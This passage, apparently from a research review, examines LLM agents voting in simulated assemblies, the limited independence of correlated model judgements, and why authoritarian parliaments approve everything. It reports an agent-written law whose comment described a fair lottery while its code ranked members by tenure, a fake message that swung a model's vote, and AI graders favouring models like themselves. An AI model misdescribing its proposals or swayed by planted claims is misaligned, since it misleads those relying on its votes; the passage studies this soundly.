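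But these rejections don't all show that members found something wrong. Every model except GPT-5.4 Nano enacted between 51 and 101 laws, although the number proposed ranged from 64 to 543. A lake needs only so many catch limits, and all five agents could propose a law in the same round, so members may have voted down many laws because they already had a similar one. In the Claude town, an administrator checked for duplicates before the vote, which alone would make its members look more agreeable than the fishery's.

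### Laws that remove a member

Under fatal scarcity, expelling one agent early could save the other four. Agents often proposed laws that would expel members, but they passed only 6 of the 366 (1.6%) whose preview named the agents who would have to leave.

Self-interest explains part of this. Nearly all of these laws set a general rule instead of naming anyone, such as keeping the longest-serving members, so authors learned only from the trial run who would be removed. Under fatal scarcity and without extended reasoning, authors voted for their own removal law 66% of the time when the trial run named only other agents, but 19% when it also named the author. Such a change of mind could not appear in Emergence AI's towns, because an author there is automatically counted as voting in favour.

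Members who would have stayed also usually voted against the expulsion laws. Under fatal scarcity, they supported them 18% of the time, compared with 6% for members who would have had to leave. They may have had a good reason, since 91 of the 118 laws would have expelled at least two agents at once, while a full lake could still feed four.

But refusing was not safe either. Only one of the 40 groups facing fatal scarcity reached the final round without anyone starving. That group, a Sonnet 4.5 group, passed a law 3–2 that expelled four of its five members, including the law's author. A comment in the law described a fair lottery, but the code ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. The voters had seen a one-sentence summary and a list of effects, but not the code.

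Such votes were largely unnecessary when each group started with 100 units in a shared treasury. Agents then proposed only 15 laws that named someone for removal, and ten of the 40 groups kept all five members alive. An assembly may have no record of refusing harsh measures simply because its members have enough and nobody proposes any.

### The same law with its victim shown or hidden

Members passed removal laws more often when the preview, a trial run of the law, named nobody. The preview named nobody when the law would expel someone only under conditions that didn't yet hold. To find out whether the preview caused the difference, Rehm took one such law from a game and put edited versions of it to all eight models.

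The law applied when fish ran low. It cut everyone's catch limit and then expelled any agent that was not getting enough to survive. Rehm changed two things:

1. **When the law applied.** In the immediate version, fish were already low enough to trigger it, so the preview named an agent and said it would leave the game. In the deferred version, the law would apply only if the stock later fell to 10 units, so the preview listed no effects.
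2. **What it did.** In a harmless version, the last line raised the struggling agent's catch limit instead of expelling it.

The table shows the share of votes in favour, from 2,382 usable ballots across these four versions and a fifth version that named the future victim.

| What the law does to the struggling agent | Applies now | Applies only if fish run low later |
|---|---|---|
| Expels it | 8% | 55% |
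| Raises its catch limit | 60% | 63% |

When the preview showed the removal, the law received 52 percentage points less support if it expelled the agent than if it helped the agent. The difference was only 8 points when the removal was deferred.

Most voters had noticed the removal. The summary on the ballot mentioned it, and two-thirds of those voting on a deferred removal described it in their own reasons. Replacing the summary with the full code raised that share to 80% and cut support for the deferred removal from 74% to 35%, but it also cut support for the deferred harmless law from 81% to 45%. Voters became warier of both laws but not much better at telling them apart. They still approved the deferred removal about eight times as often as the immediate one.

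Some of this preference is reasonable, so the gap between 8% and 55% isn't due to carelessness alone. A deferred law may never expel anyone. Across all the fishery games, agents enacted 66 deferred removal laws, and the group later lost a member to expulsion in only 24 of those cases. A member might also accept a removal during a crisis but refuse the same one today.

A follow-up experiment gives clearer evidence of carelessness. Rehm kept the deferred law and added one true sentence naming the agent it would expel. A careful voter could already have worked out who that was, because the ballot showed which agent was catching too little. When the sentence named the voter, support fell from 54% to 15%. Many of these voters had missed a reason to refuse the law that was already on the ballot.

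Naming another agent lowered average support only from 56% to 51%. But support fell by 33 points in Sonnet 4.5 and 20 points in Haiku 4.5, while it rose by 33 points in Mistral Small 4.

The two Claude models also differed in the main experiment, though neither approved any of its 60 immediate removals. Haiku approved all 60 deferred removals and all 60 deferred harmless laws. Sonnet approved 20 of the deferred removals and 39 of the deferred harmless laws, and it approved none of the removals when the ballot named the victim. Both models tended to vote the same way when given the same ballot again, so the 60 ballots amount to roughly a dozen separate situations.

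Most of these models examined the effects listed in the preview but did much less to work out the ones it left out. The games contain similar cases. One group running on Qwen 3.5 122B voted 5–0 for a law whose preview showed all five members staying, and two rounds later the law expelled four of them. A Sonnet 4.5 group enacted a law to prepare for population growth, although the game had none. Another group enacted payments to poor members, but the accounting rules would cancel each payment when it fell due. The trial run missed this fault because nobody was poor enough at the time to trigger a payment.

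Operators can reduce this problem by testing each proposal under several possible futures, such as a shortage or the loss of a member, and listing on the ballot who would lose in each. This takes little work when laws are programs. When laws are in ordinary language, someone has to work out the consequences, and it should be an agent other than the author.

### More reasoning and more yes votes

Extended reasoning made proposals in the fishery more likely to pass, although one might expect careful voters to refuse more often. Under fatal scarcity, the passage rate rose from 24% to 62%, and the number of groups that finished without starvation rose from one to eleven out of 40. Support grew most for ordinary measures such as catch limits, whose passage rate rose from 33% to 87%. The rate for laws that named someone for removal rose only from 2% to 13%.

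Mistral Large 3 provides an accidental comparison. Its passage rate hardly changed, and Rehm found in a related experiment that the service running the model did not support extended reasoning.

That experiment suggests that reasoning helped because it made votes depend more on whether the law would do any good, as scrutiny should. Rehm showed voters a fixed law that expelled one named agent, and compared how five of the models voted with and without extended reasoning. Across 1,800 pairs of ballots, reasoning changed 252 votes from no to yes and 124 from yes to no. When fish were plentiful and the removal would save nobody, reasoning lowered support by 2 points. When scarcity was fatal and the removal would save the other four agents, reasoning raised support by 14 points.

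When an operator upgrades an assembly to a stronger model, approval may rise because the members understand the proposals better, not because they have become lax.

### Parliaments with parties and lobbyists

Unlike the fishery's agents, which all began in the same position, the simulated legislators in *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) have conflicting interests from the start. They vote on 100 fictional bills, each of which helps some industries and harms others. Some legislators represent a district that gains or loses from a bill, while others hold their seats through a party list. A committee of nine first decides whether to stop, shrink, keep or expand a bill. Lobby groups then brief chosen legislators and offer campaign money, and the whole parliament debates and votes.

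| Model | Bills stopped in committee | Passage rate in the full parliament | Share of all bills enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 28% | 94% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 92% | 90% |
| Qwen3 14B | 7% | 80% | 74% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 21% | 65% | 52% |

The full parliaments running on gpt-oss and Llama passed nearly the same share of bills, but only the gpt-oss committee stopped many. When Onami and colleagues removed the committee, gpt-oss enacted about 21 percentage points more bills, so its full parliament probably passed most of what the committee would have stopped. Llama's committee made little difference. An operator who saw only the final votes could not tell which assembly had a working check.

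The reasons for voting no also differed between models. Without a briefing, Gemma's legislators seldom supported bills that harmed their own interests, and their support rose with the benefits. Qwen's legislators gave little weight to their own interests. They supported about 90% of bills after a briefing from a group that stood to gain and about 30% after one from a group that stood to lose. The groups chose whom to brief, so they may have picked legislators who already leaned their way. But if the briefings drove the votes, Qwen's legislators deferred to the groups as much when they voted no as when they voted yes. The groups could mislead legislators and tended to slant their claims in their own favour.

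Parties also had a large influence. Legislators from party lists voted with their party 94% to 100% of the time, as their instructions encouraged. Removing party discipline changed the outcome for 29% of bills, more than any other change tested. But it didn't consistently make refusal more or less common, because parties can vote together for a bill as well as against it. Debate changed few votes. Depending on the model, 1.5% to 5.2% of legislators who had first declared for or against a bill later voted differently.

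A parliament may reject a third of its bills with little scrutiny, because members can follow a party or a lobbyist in voting against a bill without examining it.

### Competition and assigned loyalties

In *NomicLaw*, agents draft rival rules and vote on them. An agent earns ten points if its rule wins and five if the vote is tied. When ten different models played together, 30 of 120 rounds produced no winner. Agents in groups of five identical copies generally voted for their own drafts more often, and Llama 2 agents did so 87% of the time. Copies of one model may share values and still fail to agree when each gains from winning.

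Srinivasan and Patapati (2025), in *Democracy-in-Silico*, gave their agents painful memories, fears and hidden agendas, and then varied the rules of their legislature. Over ten sessions with weak rules and free debate, the agents enacted two policies on average, amid threats and gridlock. Adding a charter that told them to put public welfare first and include minorities raised the average to six. Adding an AI mediator that drafted compromises raised it to nine. These averages are counts of enacted policies, not passage rates, and come from few runs. They suggest that changing the rules can move the same characters from deadlock to steady lawmaking. The mediator may have improved the drafts before the vote, so the extra laws don't imply less scrutiny.

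*On the Democratic Society of LLM Agents* describes agents that must decide together whether to build a dam before a flood. Letting them propose policies and vote on them significantly influenced their willingness to cooperate, which is further evidence that agents' behavior depends on the procedure as well as the model.

Agents can also vote no on behalf of the people they represent. *Training AI to Govern for Us* (2026) describes how thirty Stanford students each briefed an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 about their political views. In a first test, the agents matched their students' votes on shareholder proposals 62% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The agents then met in a legislature to vote on the three proposals that had divided the class most. They could buy each other's votes with tokens, and they cast votes on both sides.

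But a divided vote does not show that agents are attending to the people they represent. These agents' votes did not reliably reflect their students' interests. One agent voted against all of its student's preferences without a clear explanation, and another switched sides on the proposal its student cared about most. Many spent tokens on agents that already agreed with them, perhaps carelessly because the tokens had no value outside the game.

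In a hobbyist's model of the US Congress, whether bills passed depended on the interests the designer gave the agents. *SimCongress* (D_ashe, 2026) modelled all 535 members using voting records, public statements, committee assignments, donor data and polls. Bills that had stalled for decades passed easily. A ban on insider trading by members of Congress received 98% approval, and a measure to get money out of elections 95%. After D_ashe added self-preservation, incentives and a strong sense of "the other side", the same bills died in committee.

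This is weak evidence, because D_ashe gives few details of the method and changed the agents to make the results realistic. It suggests that agents with a politician's record but no stake in the outcome may approve popular ideas almost unanimously. The agents could have approved these bills on their merits, as many people would.

### Which conditions produce refusals

Personal loss is the most reliable cause of a no vote in these experiments. In the test with the fixed removal law, voters supported expelling another agent on 50% of ballots and expelling themselves on 15%. In the replay, however, members who stood to lose something often voted yes until the loss was stated on the ballot.

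Harm to others had a weaker effect. Telling voters that the expelled agent would not survive lowered support for expelling another agent by 10 points. Support fell by 28 points when the instructions included a procedural rule that allowed removal only after a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning. Voters reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots whatever they were told, so an assembly's stated concerns do not reliably predict how it will vote.

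Scarcity by itself did not make members refuse. Support for the fixed removal law was about 50 points higher when fish were scarce than when they were plentiful, and the passage rate for all laws barely changed. Scarcity matters because it leads members to propose measures that impose losses, which gives those who expect to lose a reason to object.

Rival interests also produce opposition, but their effect depends on what members have to gain and whom they follow. Instructions can override those interests. Under fatal scarcity, agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time. The rate rose to 91% after a note praising sacrifice for the community and fell to 2.5% after a note telling them to put their own survival first. The note praising sacrifice also endorsed removals and promised a reward, so it did more than encourage public spirit.

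Social pressure had less effect than false information. Threats, rewards for silence and pressure not to criticise produced no clear change in approval in a small trial with four models. But when Rehm searched for a message that would change Qwen 3.5 Flash's vote, a fake official correction raised its support for a removal from 3 of 40 ballots to 37. The message falsely claimed that fish were scarce and that the victim had agreed to leave and would receive support. Members that can refuse are therefore a weak safeguard if they can't check the facts they receive.

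The Claude town's proposals mostly lacked the features that made agents refuse in these experiments. Even its inaction tax named nobody, so each busy agent could expect someone else to pay. In that respect it resembled the deferred removal, which agents often approved even when they were the ones at risk. A ballot listing who would pay the tax, and how much, would have better tested whether the town's members could say no.

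## How many independent judgements a vote contains

An operator may learn little more from ten votes than from one, even if every member of the assembly reads the proposal, thinks it over and votes honestly. Members that run on the same model tend to miss the same flaws, and this can happen even when no member defers to another.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a group's vote over one person's is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that decides by majority between two options, one of which is correct, and it has two conditions:

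- **Competence:** every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half.
- **Independence:** whether one voter is right has no bearing on the probability that another is right.

If both conditions hold, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 78% of the time, and the majority in a group of nine is right 90% of the time.

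The theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a tax would bankrupt half the town. There may be no correct answer to whether the town should prefer equality to growth.

Independence is hard to achieve. A secret ballot stops members from copying each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that votes can still be correlated through common causes, such as shared evidence, concepts or methods. Members of a one-model assembly share their training and much of their prompt, so a summary that misleads one of them will probably mislead the rest.

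A larger group can do worse than a smaller one on misleading questions. If each voter is right only 40% of the time on some kind of proposal, the majority in a group of nine is right 27% of the time.

### The effective number of votes

The **effective number of votes** is how many independent votes would carry as much information as the correlated votes actually cast. For n votes it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

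where r is the average correlation between two members' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the members always err together.

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula from the variance of the average vote, where a right vote counts as 1 and a wrong vote as 0. The average of n independent votes varies less as n grows, because errors tend to cancel out. Correlated errors cancel less, so the variance is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if the votes were independent. Dividing n by that factor gives the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much.

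| Correlation r | Ten votes are worth | A hundred votes are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The effective number of independent votes cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between members' votes, no matter how many members an operator adds. If r is 0.6, a million votes count as fewer than two independent votes.

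An operator can't work out r from the tally alone. Competent, independent voters will mostly agree when the proposals are sound, so their agreement doesn't show whether they make the same mistakes. To measure r, the operator needs some proposals whose quality is already known.

The effective number also doesn't show how often every member will be wrong at once. Suppose three members are each wrong half the time, and no two of them have correlated errors. Depending on how the errors combine, all three could be wrong together on a quarter of proposals or on none. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that correlations between pairs cannot determine how often all members fail together. In the paper's test of 67 models from 21 providers, all the models failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. The rate predicted from correlations between pairs was about 2%.

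### When unanimity is too good to be true

If ten independent voters are each right 80% of the time, all ten will approve a sound proposal about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰) and a flawed one about one time in ten million (0.2¹⁰). A 10–0 vote is therefore about a million times as likely for a sound proposal as for a flawed one.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the assembly approves everything. A sound proposal then gets a 10–0 vote 11.6% of the time (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.107), and a flawed one gets it just over 1% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities falls to about 12 to 1. With a 50% chance that the assembly approves everything, the ratio is only 1.1 to 1.

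| Unanimous votes | Voters certainly independent | 1% chance of approving everything | 50% chance of approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 13 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 4 | 256 to 1 | 36 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 10 | about a million to 1 | 12 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 20 | about a trillion to 1 | 2.1 to 1 | 1.01 to 1 |

An operator who believed beforehand that 80% of proposals were sound would be 98% sure that a proposal was sound after a 10–0 vote in the 1% case, but only 82% sure in the 50% case. In the 1% case, a 10–0 vote is slightly weaker evidence than a 2–0 vote. Each extra yes supports the proposal, but it also makes it more likely that the assembly approves everything.

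*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses how further unanimous agreement can reduce confidence in a conclusion. In one example, witnesses at a police line-up normally pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But in 1% of line-ups, a flaw in the procedure leads them to pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If half of all suspects are guilty, confidence in guilt peaks below 95%, with three unanimous witnesses, and falls as more witnesses agree.

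Gunn and colleagues also found the idea in ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, the high court, tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges, and if all of them voted to convict, the defendant went free. The Talmud explains that the court had to postpone a sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. In Gunn and colleagues' model, where a small share of trials are biased against the defendant, the rule substantially reduces false convictions. They caution that real judges talked to each other, so the model's exact numbers are unlikely to be right.

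An operator could examine a sample of unanimous decisions more closely instead of rejecting every unanimous proposal. Rejecting them all would block many good proposals and might encourage members to have someone cast a token vote against.

Repeated unanimity is evidence that voters are not judging independently. Ten independent voters who are each right 80% of the time would rarely all approve a sound proposal, and the chance of three such 10–0 votes in a row is about one in 800. If the operator initially thought there was a 1% chance that the assembly approves everything, three unanimous votes on sound proposals should raise that estimate to 9%, then 47%, then 89%.

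A long run of unanimous votes could also mean that the voters are better than 80% accurate. Ten independent voters who are each right 99% of the time would all approve a sound proposal about 90% of the time. The run is evidence against the voters being both independent and only moderately accurate, but it can't distinguish excellent voters from those who approve proposals regardless of merit.

An assembly can also have this problem without approving everything. Suppose its members are independent and 80% accurate on most proposals, but 1% of flawed proposals contain a flaw that their shared model cannot detect. All ten members approve those proposals, so the ratio for a 10–0 vote is about 11 to 1, nearly as low as before.

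### Ten votes from one model

Researchers can measure how much copies of a model err together. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched the correct ones. Each model judged every item ten times, with some randomness in its output. On the main set of items, the correlation between a model's judgements ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

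Estimates of quantities show a similar pattern. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers Fermi questions, which ask for a rough figure that few people know. The errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91, so thirty answers were equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones. Debate did not fix this. On one of four data sets, debate in teams of five removed 93% of the spread between the agents' estimates but made them only 2.1% more accurate than a single agent's.

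Members of an assembly have different roles and memories, so their errors may overlap less than those of identical copies reading identical text. The evidence is mixed. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that telling copies of a model to use different strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, did not help in a maths competition. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), however, groups with varied personas or models needed fewer members to match the accuracy of sixteen identical agents.

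### Different models, similar mistakes

Using models from several companies does not make their judgements fully independent, because their mistakes overlap too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. They looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since accurate models naturally agree on right answers. Pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, against 33% expected by chance, and 42% of the time on the larger one, against 13% expected by chance.

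Models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure of similarity that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The researchers also had nine models mark the answers of 39 others. The markers gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. This was partly because similar models were also more accurate, but a weaker link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.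 If the same holds for proposals, copies of the author's model are poorly suited to catching the author's mistakes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula for effective votes to nine models from seven families. The models answered 3,000 questions about language, such as whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. A hundred people had answered each question, and their majority answer counted as correct. The nine models were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes, compared with between 4.0 and 5.8 for ten people by the same formula.

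On one set of 1,000 questions, the nine models were unanimous 319 times and wrong in 9.1% of those cases. Independent voters with the same accuracy would have been wrong in about 0.02% of their unanimous votes. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of the models' errors may be defensible. But even on questions where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

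More models add very little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used questions of the same kinds and found that 32 models were worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes. The paper also measured how closely the panel's split matched the split among people, and by that standard the 32 models were worth 2.3 to 3.75 human answers.

AI models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At these correlations, ten model forecasts are equivalent to 1.3 independent forecasts, and ten human forecasts are equivalent to between 2.7 and 5.3.

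Two models can be close to independent on one task but not on another. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, although the other models in the study had a correlation of 0.90 with each other. In Kohli's main test, Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair, at 0.60. An operator therefore can't assume that a low correlation found in one study will hold for an assembly that votes on something else.

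These studies mostly used questions with right answers. An assembly also needs members that raise different objections, and models may be too alike for that. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical answers. When a model answered the same prompt repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair.

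*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that those scores exaggerate the problem. Answers to the same prompt share a topic and vocabulary, so they look similar even when their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers with different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real, but nobody had measured how similar people's answers would be. In the paper's own test, 80.5% of 750 metaphors from 15 models compared time to a river, though time was one of the least varied of twelve topics. Changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers, so an operator might get a wider range of objections by asking for one.

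### How much independence mixing adds

Four studies compared closely related models with less related ones. The fourth, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), tested 15 open models on true and false claims. The table converts each correlation into the number of independent judgements in ten votes.

| Study | Closely related | Less related | Ten votes are worth |
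|---|---|---|---|
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 0.91 (same model) | 0.59 (different models) | 1.1, rising to 1.6 |
| Kohli, main test | 0.44 (same family) | 0.39 (different families) | 2.0, rising to 2.2 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 (same family) | 0.46 (different families) | 1.7, rising to 1.9 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 (same family) | 0.26 (different families) | 2.4, rising to 3.0 |

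Mixing adds about half a vote or less in each case. The tasks differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but none comes close to ten independent votes.

Even a real fall in correlation may not stop many bad proposals. Gorbett and colleagues use a standard formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

e₁e₂ + r√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

Here e₁ and e₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims. The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Applied to two voters and a flawed proposal, the formula gives these results:

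| Pair of voters | Error rates | Correlation | Both approve a flawed proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% and 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different families | 20% and 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Different families, one weaker | 20% and 30% | 0.26 | 10.8% |
| Same family, both better | 15% and 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

Replacing one of two voters with a weaker model from another family makes their errors less correlated, but the pair performs worse. Making both voters slightly more accurate helps more than mixing model families.

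Mixing model families also made little difference to the measured results. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families and 9.8% when they came from the same family. With another type, mixing made the result slightly worse, at 8.9% for different families and 8.4% for the same family.

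### Why more disagreement need not mean better decisions

Whether disagreement helps depends on which proposals members disagree about. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) explains the distinction Brown and Kuncheva drew in 2010 between good and bad diversity. Diversity is good when the majority is right, because the majority outvotes the dissenters' errors. It is bad when the majority is wrong, because the dissenters' correct votes don't change the result.

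For example, three assemblies of five members might each decide five proposals by simple majority. In each assembly, 15 of the 25 votes are right.

| Assembly | Right votes on each proposal | Dissenting votes | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members always agree | 5, 5, 5, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 of 5 |
| Good diversity | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 10 | 5 of 5 |
| Bad diversity | 5, 4, 2, 2, 2 | 7 | 2 of 5 |

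The third assembly votes FOR less often than the first but makes worse decisions. So the lower FOR share in Emergence AI's mixed town does not by itself show that mixing models improved the voting.

In real tests, majority votes often miss answers that some of the voters got right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so that answer often won the vote.

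Smaller groups rarely beat their best member either. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) covers every group of three from a pool of models on three benchmarks. The majority vote did better than the group's best model in 9.95% of groups on the first, 4.68% on the second and 0.61% on the third.

These comparisons are somewhat unfair to mixed groups, because the researchers identified the best model after seeing the correct answers. An operator choosing in advance might pick a worse model, and a mixed group limits the damage from that mistake. Chen also found that when models were of similar quality, a group whose errors were less correlated beat repeated answers from a single model.

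Mixing model families is likely to help more if the operator also looks into dissenting votes. In a town where a measure needs six of nine votes, a single member from another family can spot a flaw and still lose 8–1. The operator could respond to that one vote by having a person or a separate test examine the measure. This would catch some of the majority's mistakes, though not those that every model shares.

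Choosing members by company is also a crude way to get members that make different errors. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members that made much the same errors as the others. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy, yet the panels became 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate and 25% to 56% more diverse by the study's measure. To do the same, an operator needs past proposals of known quality and has to compare which ones each candidate model gets wrong.

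## Why authoritarian rulers keep legislatures that approve everything

In *Research simulation*, a report for the German technology site Heise, Riethmüller saw only two explanations for the Claude town's voting record. Either the agents had passed "exclusively sensible laws", or the town was "a kind of GDR" (East Germany), where nobody could deviate from the majority. The second explanation fits poorly, since the agents had instructions not to vote for everything. But the comparison is useful, because political scientists have long asked why dictators who can impose any law by decree keep parliaments that never refuse them. Researchers' answers describe several jobs that an assembly can do without ever rejecting a proposal.

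### How such parliaments vote

Most dictatorships have a legislature. Boix and Svolik (2009) found in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* that between 1950 and the end of the twentieth century, the share of dictatorships with one fell below 60% only in the mid-1970s.

The largest of these parliaments is China's National People's Congress, or NPC, whose nearly 3,000 delegates meet once a year. It has never rejected anything, as the Yale legal scholar Changhao Wei notes in a Table.Briefings interview, *Changhao Wei* (2025). Until the late 1980s, delegates usually approved measures by unanimous consent. Some began to vote no or abstain after the NPC introduced electronic voting machines in 1990, according to The China Project's *Xi Jinping is gaining support from Party elites, the numbers say* (2021).

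In 1992 the NPC voted on the Three Gorges Dam, a project on the Yangtze river that would displace more than a million people. Of the delegates, 1,767 voted in favour, 177 voted against, 664 abstained and 25 didn't vote. In 2018 the NPC removed the two-term limit on China's presidency, which allowed Xi Jinping to stay in office. NPC Observer's *Annotated Translation* (2018) gives the result as 2,958 in favour, two against and three abstentions, with one invalid ballot and 16 delegates absent.

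| NPC vote | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Three Gorges Dam, 1992 | 67% |
| Six main annual reports, 2007 (average) | 91.2% |
| Six main annual reports, 2013 (average) | 85.3% |
| Members of the new environment committee, 2013 | 67% |
| End of presidential term limits, 2018 | 99.8% |
| Six main annual reports, 2020 (average) | 98.5% |

All of these measures passed. Two had FOR shares within the 55% to 85% range that Akkil and colleagues call healthy, and the 2013 reports were just outside it. A parliament that has never rejected anything can therefore have a healthy FOR share on some votes.

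The share in favour is still somewhat informative, because it changes with events. The environment committee got its 67% after air pollution in Beijing reached record levels. Reports on the budget and the courts got their lowest approval under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, when delegates reportedly worried about financial mismanagement and judicial corruption.

The rise since 2013 is harder to interpret, because delegates may like Xi's policies more or may be more afraid to vote no. The ballot is officially anonymous, but delegates complain that their neighbours can see which button they press. The legal scholar Jiang Ping said in 2010 that an insider had told him the voting machines could identify voters on request. The China Project concludes that both support and control probably played a part.

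### Giving potential opponents a stake

The best-known explanation for these parliaments is **co-optation**, which means giving potential opponents positions and benefits inside an institution so that they support the ruler. A ruler who relies on force alone depends on the army and police, who may eventually rebel, so it can be safer to bring some opponents in.

Gandhi and Przeworski (2007), in *Authoritarian Institutions and the Survival of Autocrats*, argue that rulers turn to legislatures when they need outsiders' cooperation or fear a rebellion. The outsiders get benefits such as money and jobs, or a say over policy. A parliament suits this bargaining because, in Gandhi and Przeworski's words, demands can surface there "without appearing as acts of resistance".

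For example, a ruler might worry that landowners in a distant region will fund an uprising. The ruler gives their leaders seats in parliament and, after some bargaining, halves a planned land tax. The leaders then vote for the tax, which passes unanimously. They changed the law, but they examined it only for harm to landowners. If the tax also ruins tenant farmers, nobody in the chamber has a reason to object.

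Gandhi and Przeworski analysed all authoritarian rulers in power between 1946 and 1996 and found evidence that these institutions helped rulers stay in office longer. Such comparisons can't fully establish that the institutions were the cause, because rulers who already feel secure may be more willing to open a parliament. The political scientist Beatriz Magaloni has also objected to the version of the theory in which rulers buy off their opponents with money, because a ruler who enriches a potentially violent opposition may be funding the next revolt.

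### Keeping the ruler's allies informed

Boix and Svolik think authoritarian rulers face the most danger from their own allies. Rivera notes that most autocrats lose power through a coup, and expects elected legislatures to make coups less likely by tying insiders to the regime.

In Boix and Svolik's model, a ruler too weak to govern alone promises allies a share of the benefits. No court can enforce this promise. If the ruler breaks it, the allies can only rebel, which is dangerous and may fail. They also struggle to tell when the ruler has broken it, because the government sometimes has nothing to share.

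Suppose the treasury is empty in two years out of ten, and the ruler secretly keeps all the money in one of the other eight. The ruler's allies then go unpaid in three years, and if they rebelled each time, they would be wrong two times in three. A council or parliament that meets regularly and follows known rules gives them a better view of the government's affairs, so they are more likely to notice when the ruler cheats them and can avoid rebelling when the treasury is empty.

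The model applies only if the allies are strong enough to threaten the ruler. Boix and Svolik illustrate this with the Politburo, the small committee at the top of the Soviet Communist Party. Before Stalin's purges of 1936–38, its members made the key decisions together and generally followed its rules. Afterwards Stalin was too powerful for them to remove. The formal rules stayed essentially the same, but Stalin chose who came and what they discussed, and often held the meetings late at night with no record of the decisions. When his health declined and he was away from Moscow more often, the other leaders went back to regular meetings with agendas and committees. They formally met 39 times in 1950, 38 in 1951 and 42 in 1952.

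Boix and Svolik also compared dictators with and without legislatures between 1945 and 2001:

| | With a legislature | Without a legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Average time in office | 8.5 years | 6.1 years |
| Share of departures caused by a coup | 20% | 58% |

After accounting for differences such as income and economic growth, dictatorships with a legislature had about one-eighth the coup risk of those without one. Earlier coups may explain part of this gap. Boix and Svolik found that dictators who took power in a coup tended to close the legislature, and a country that has just had one coup may be prone to another.

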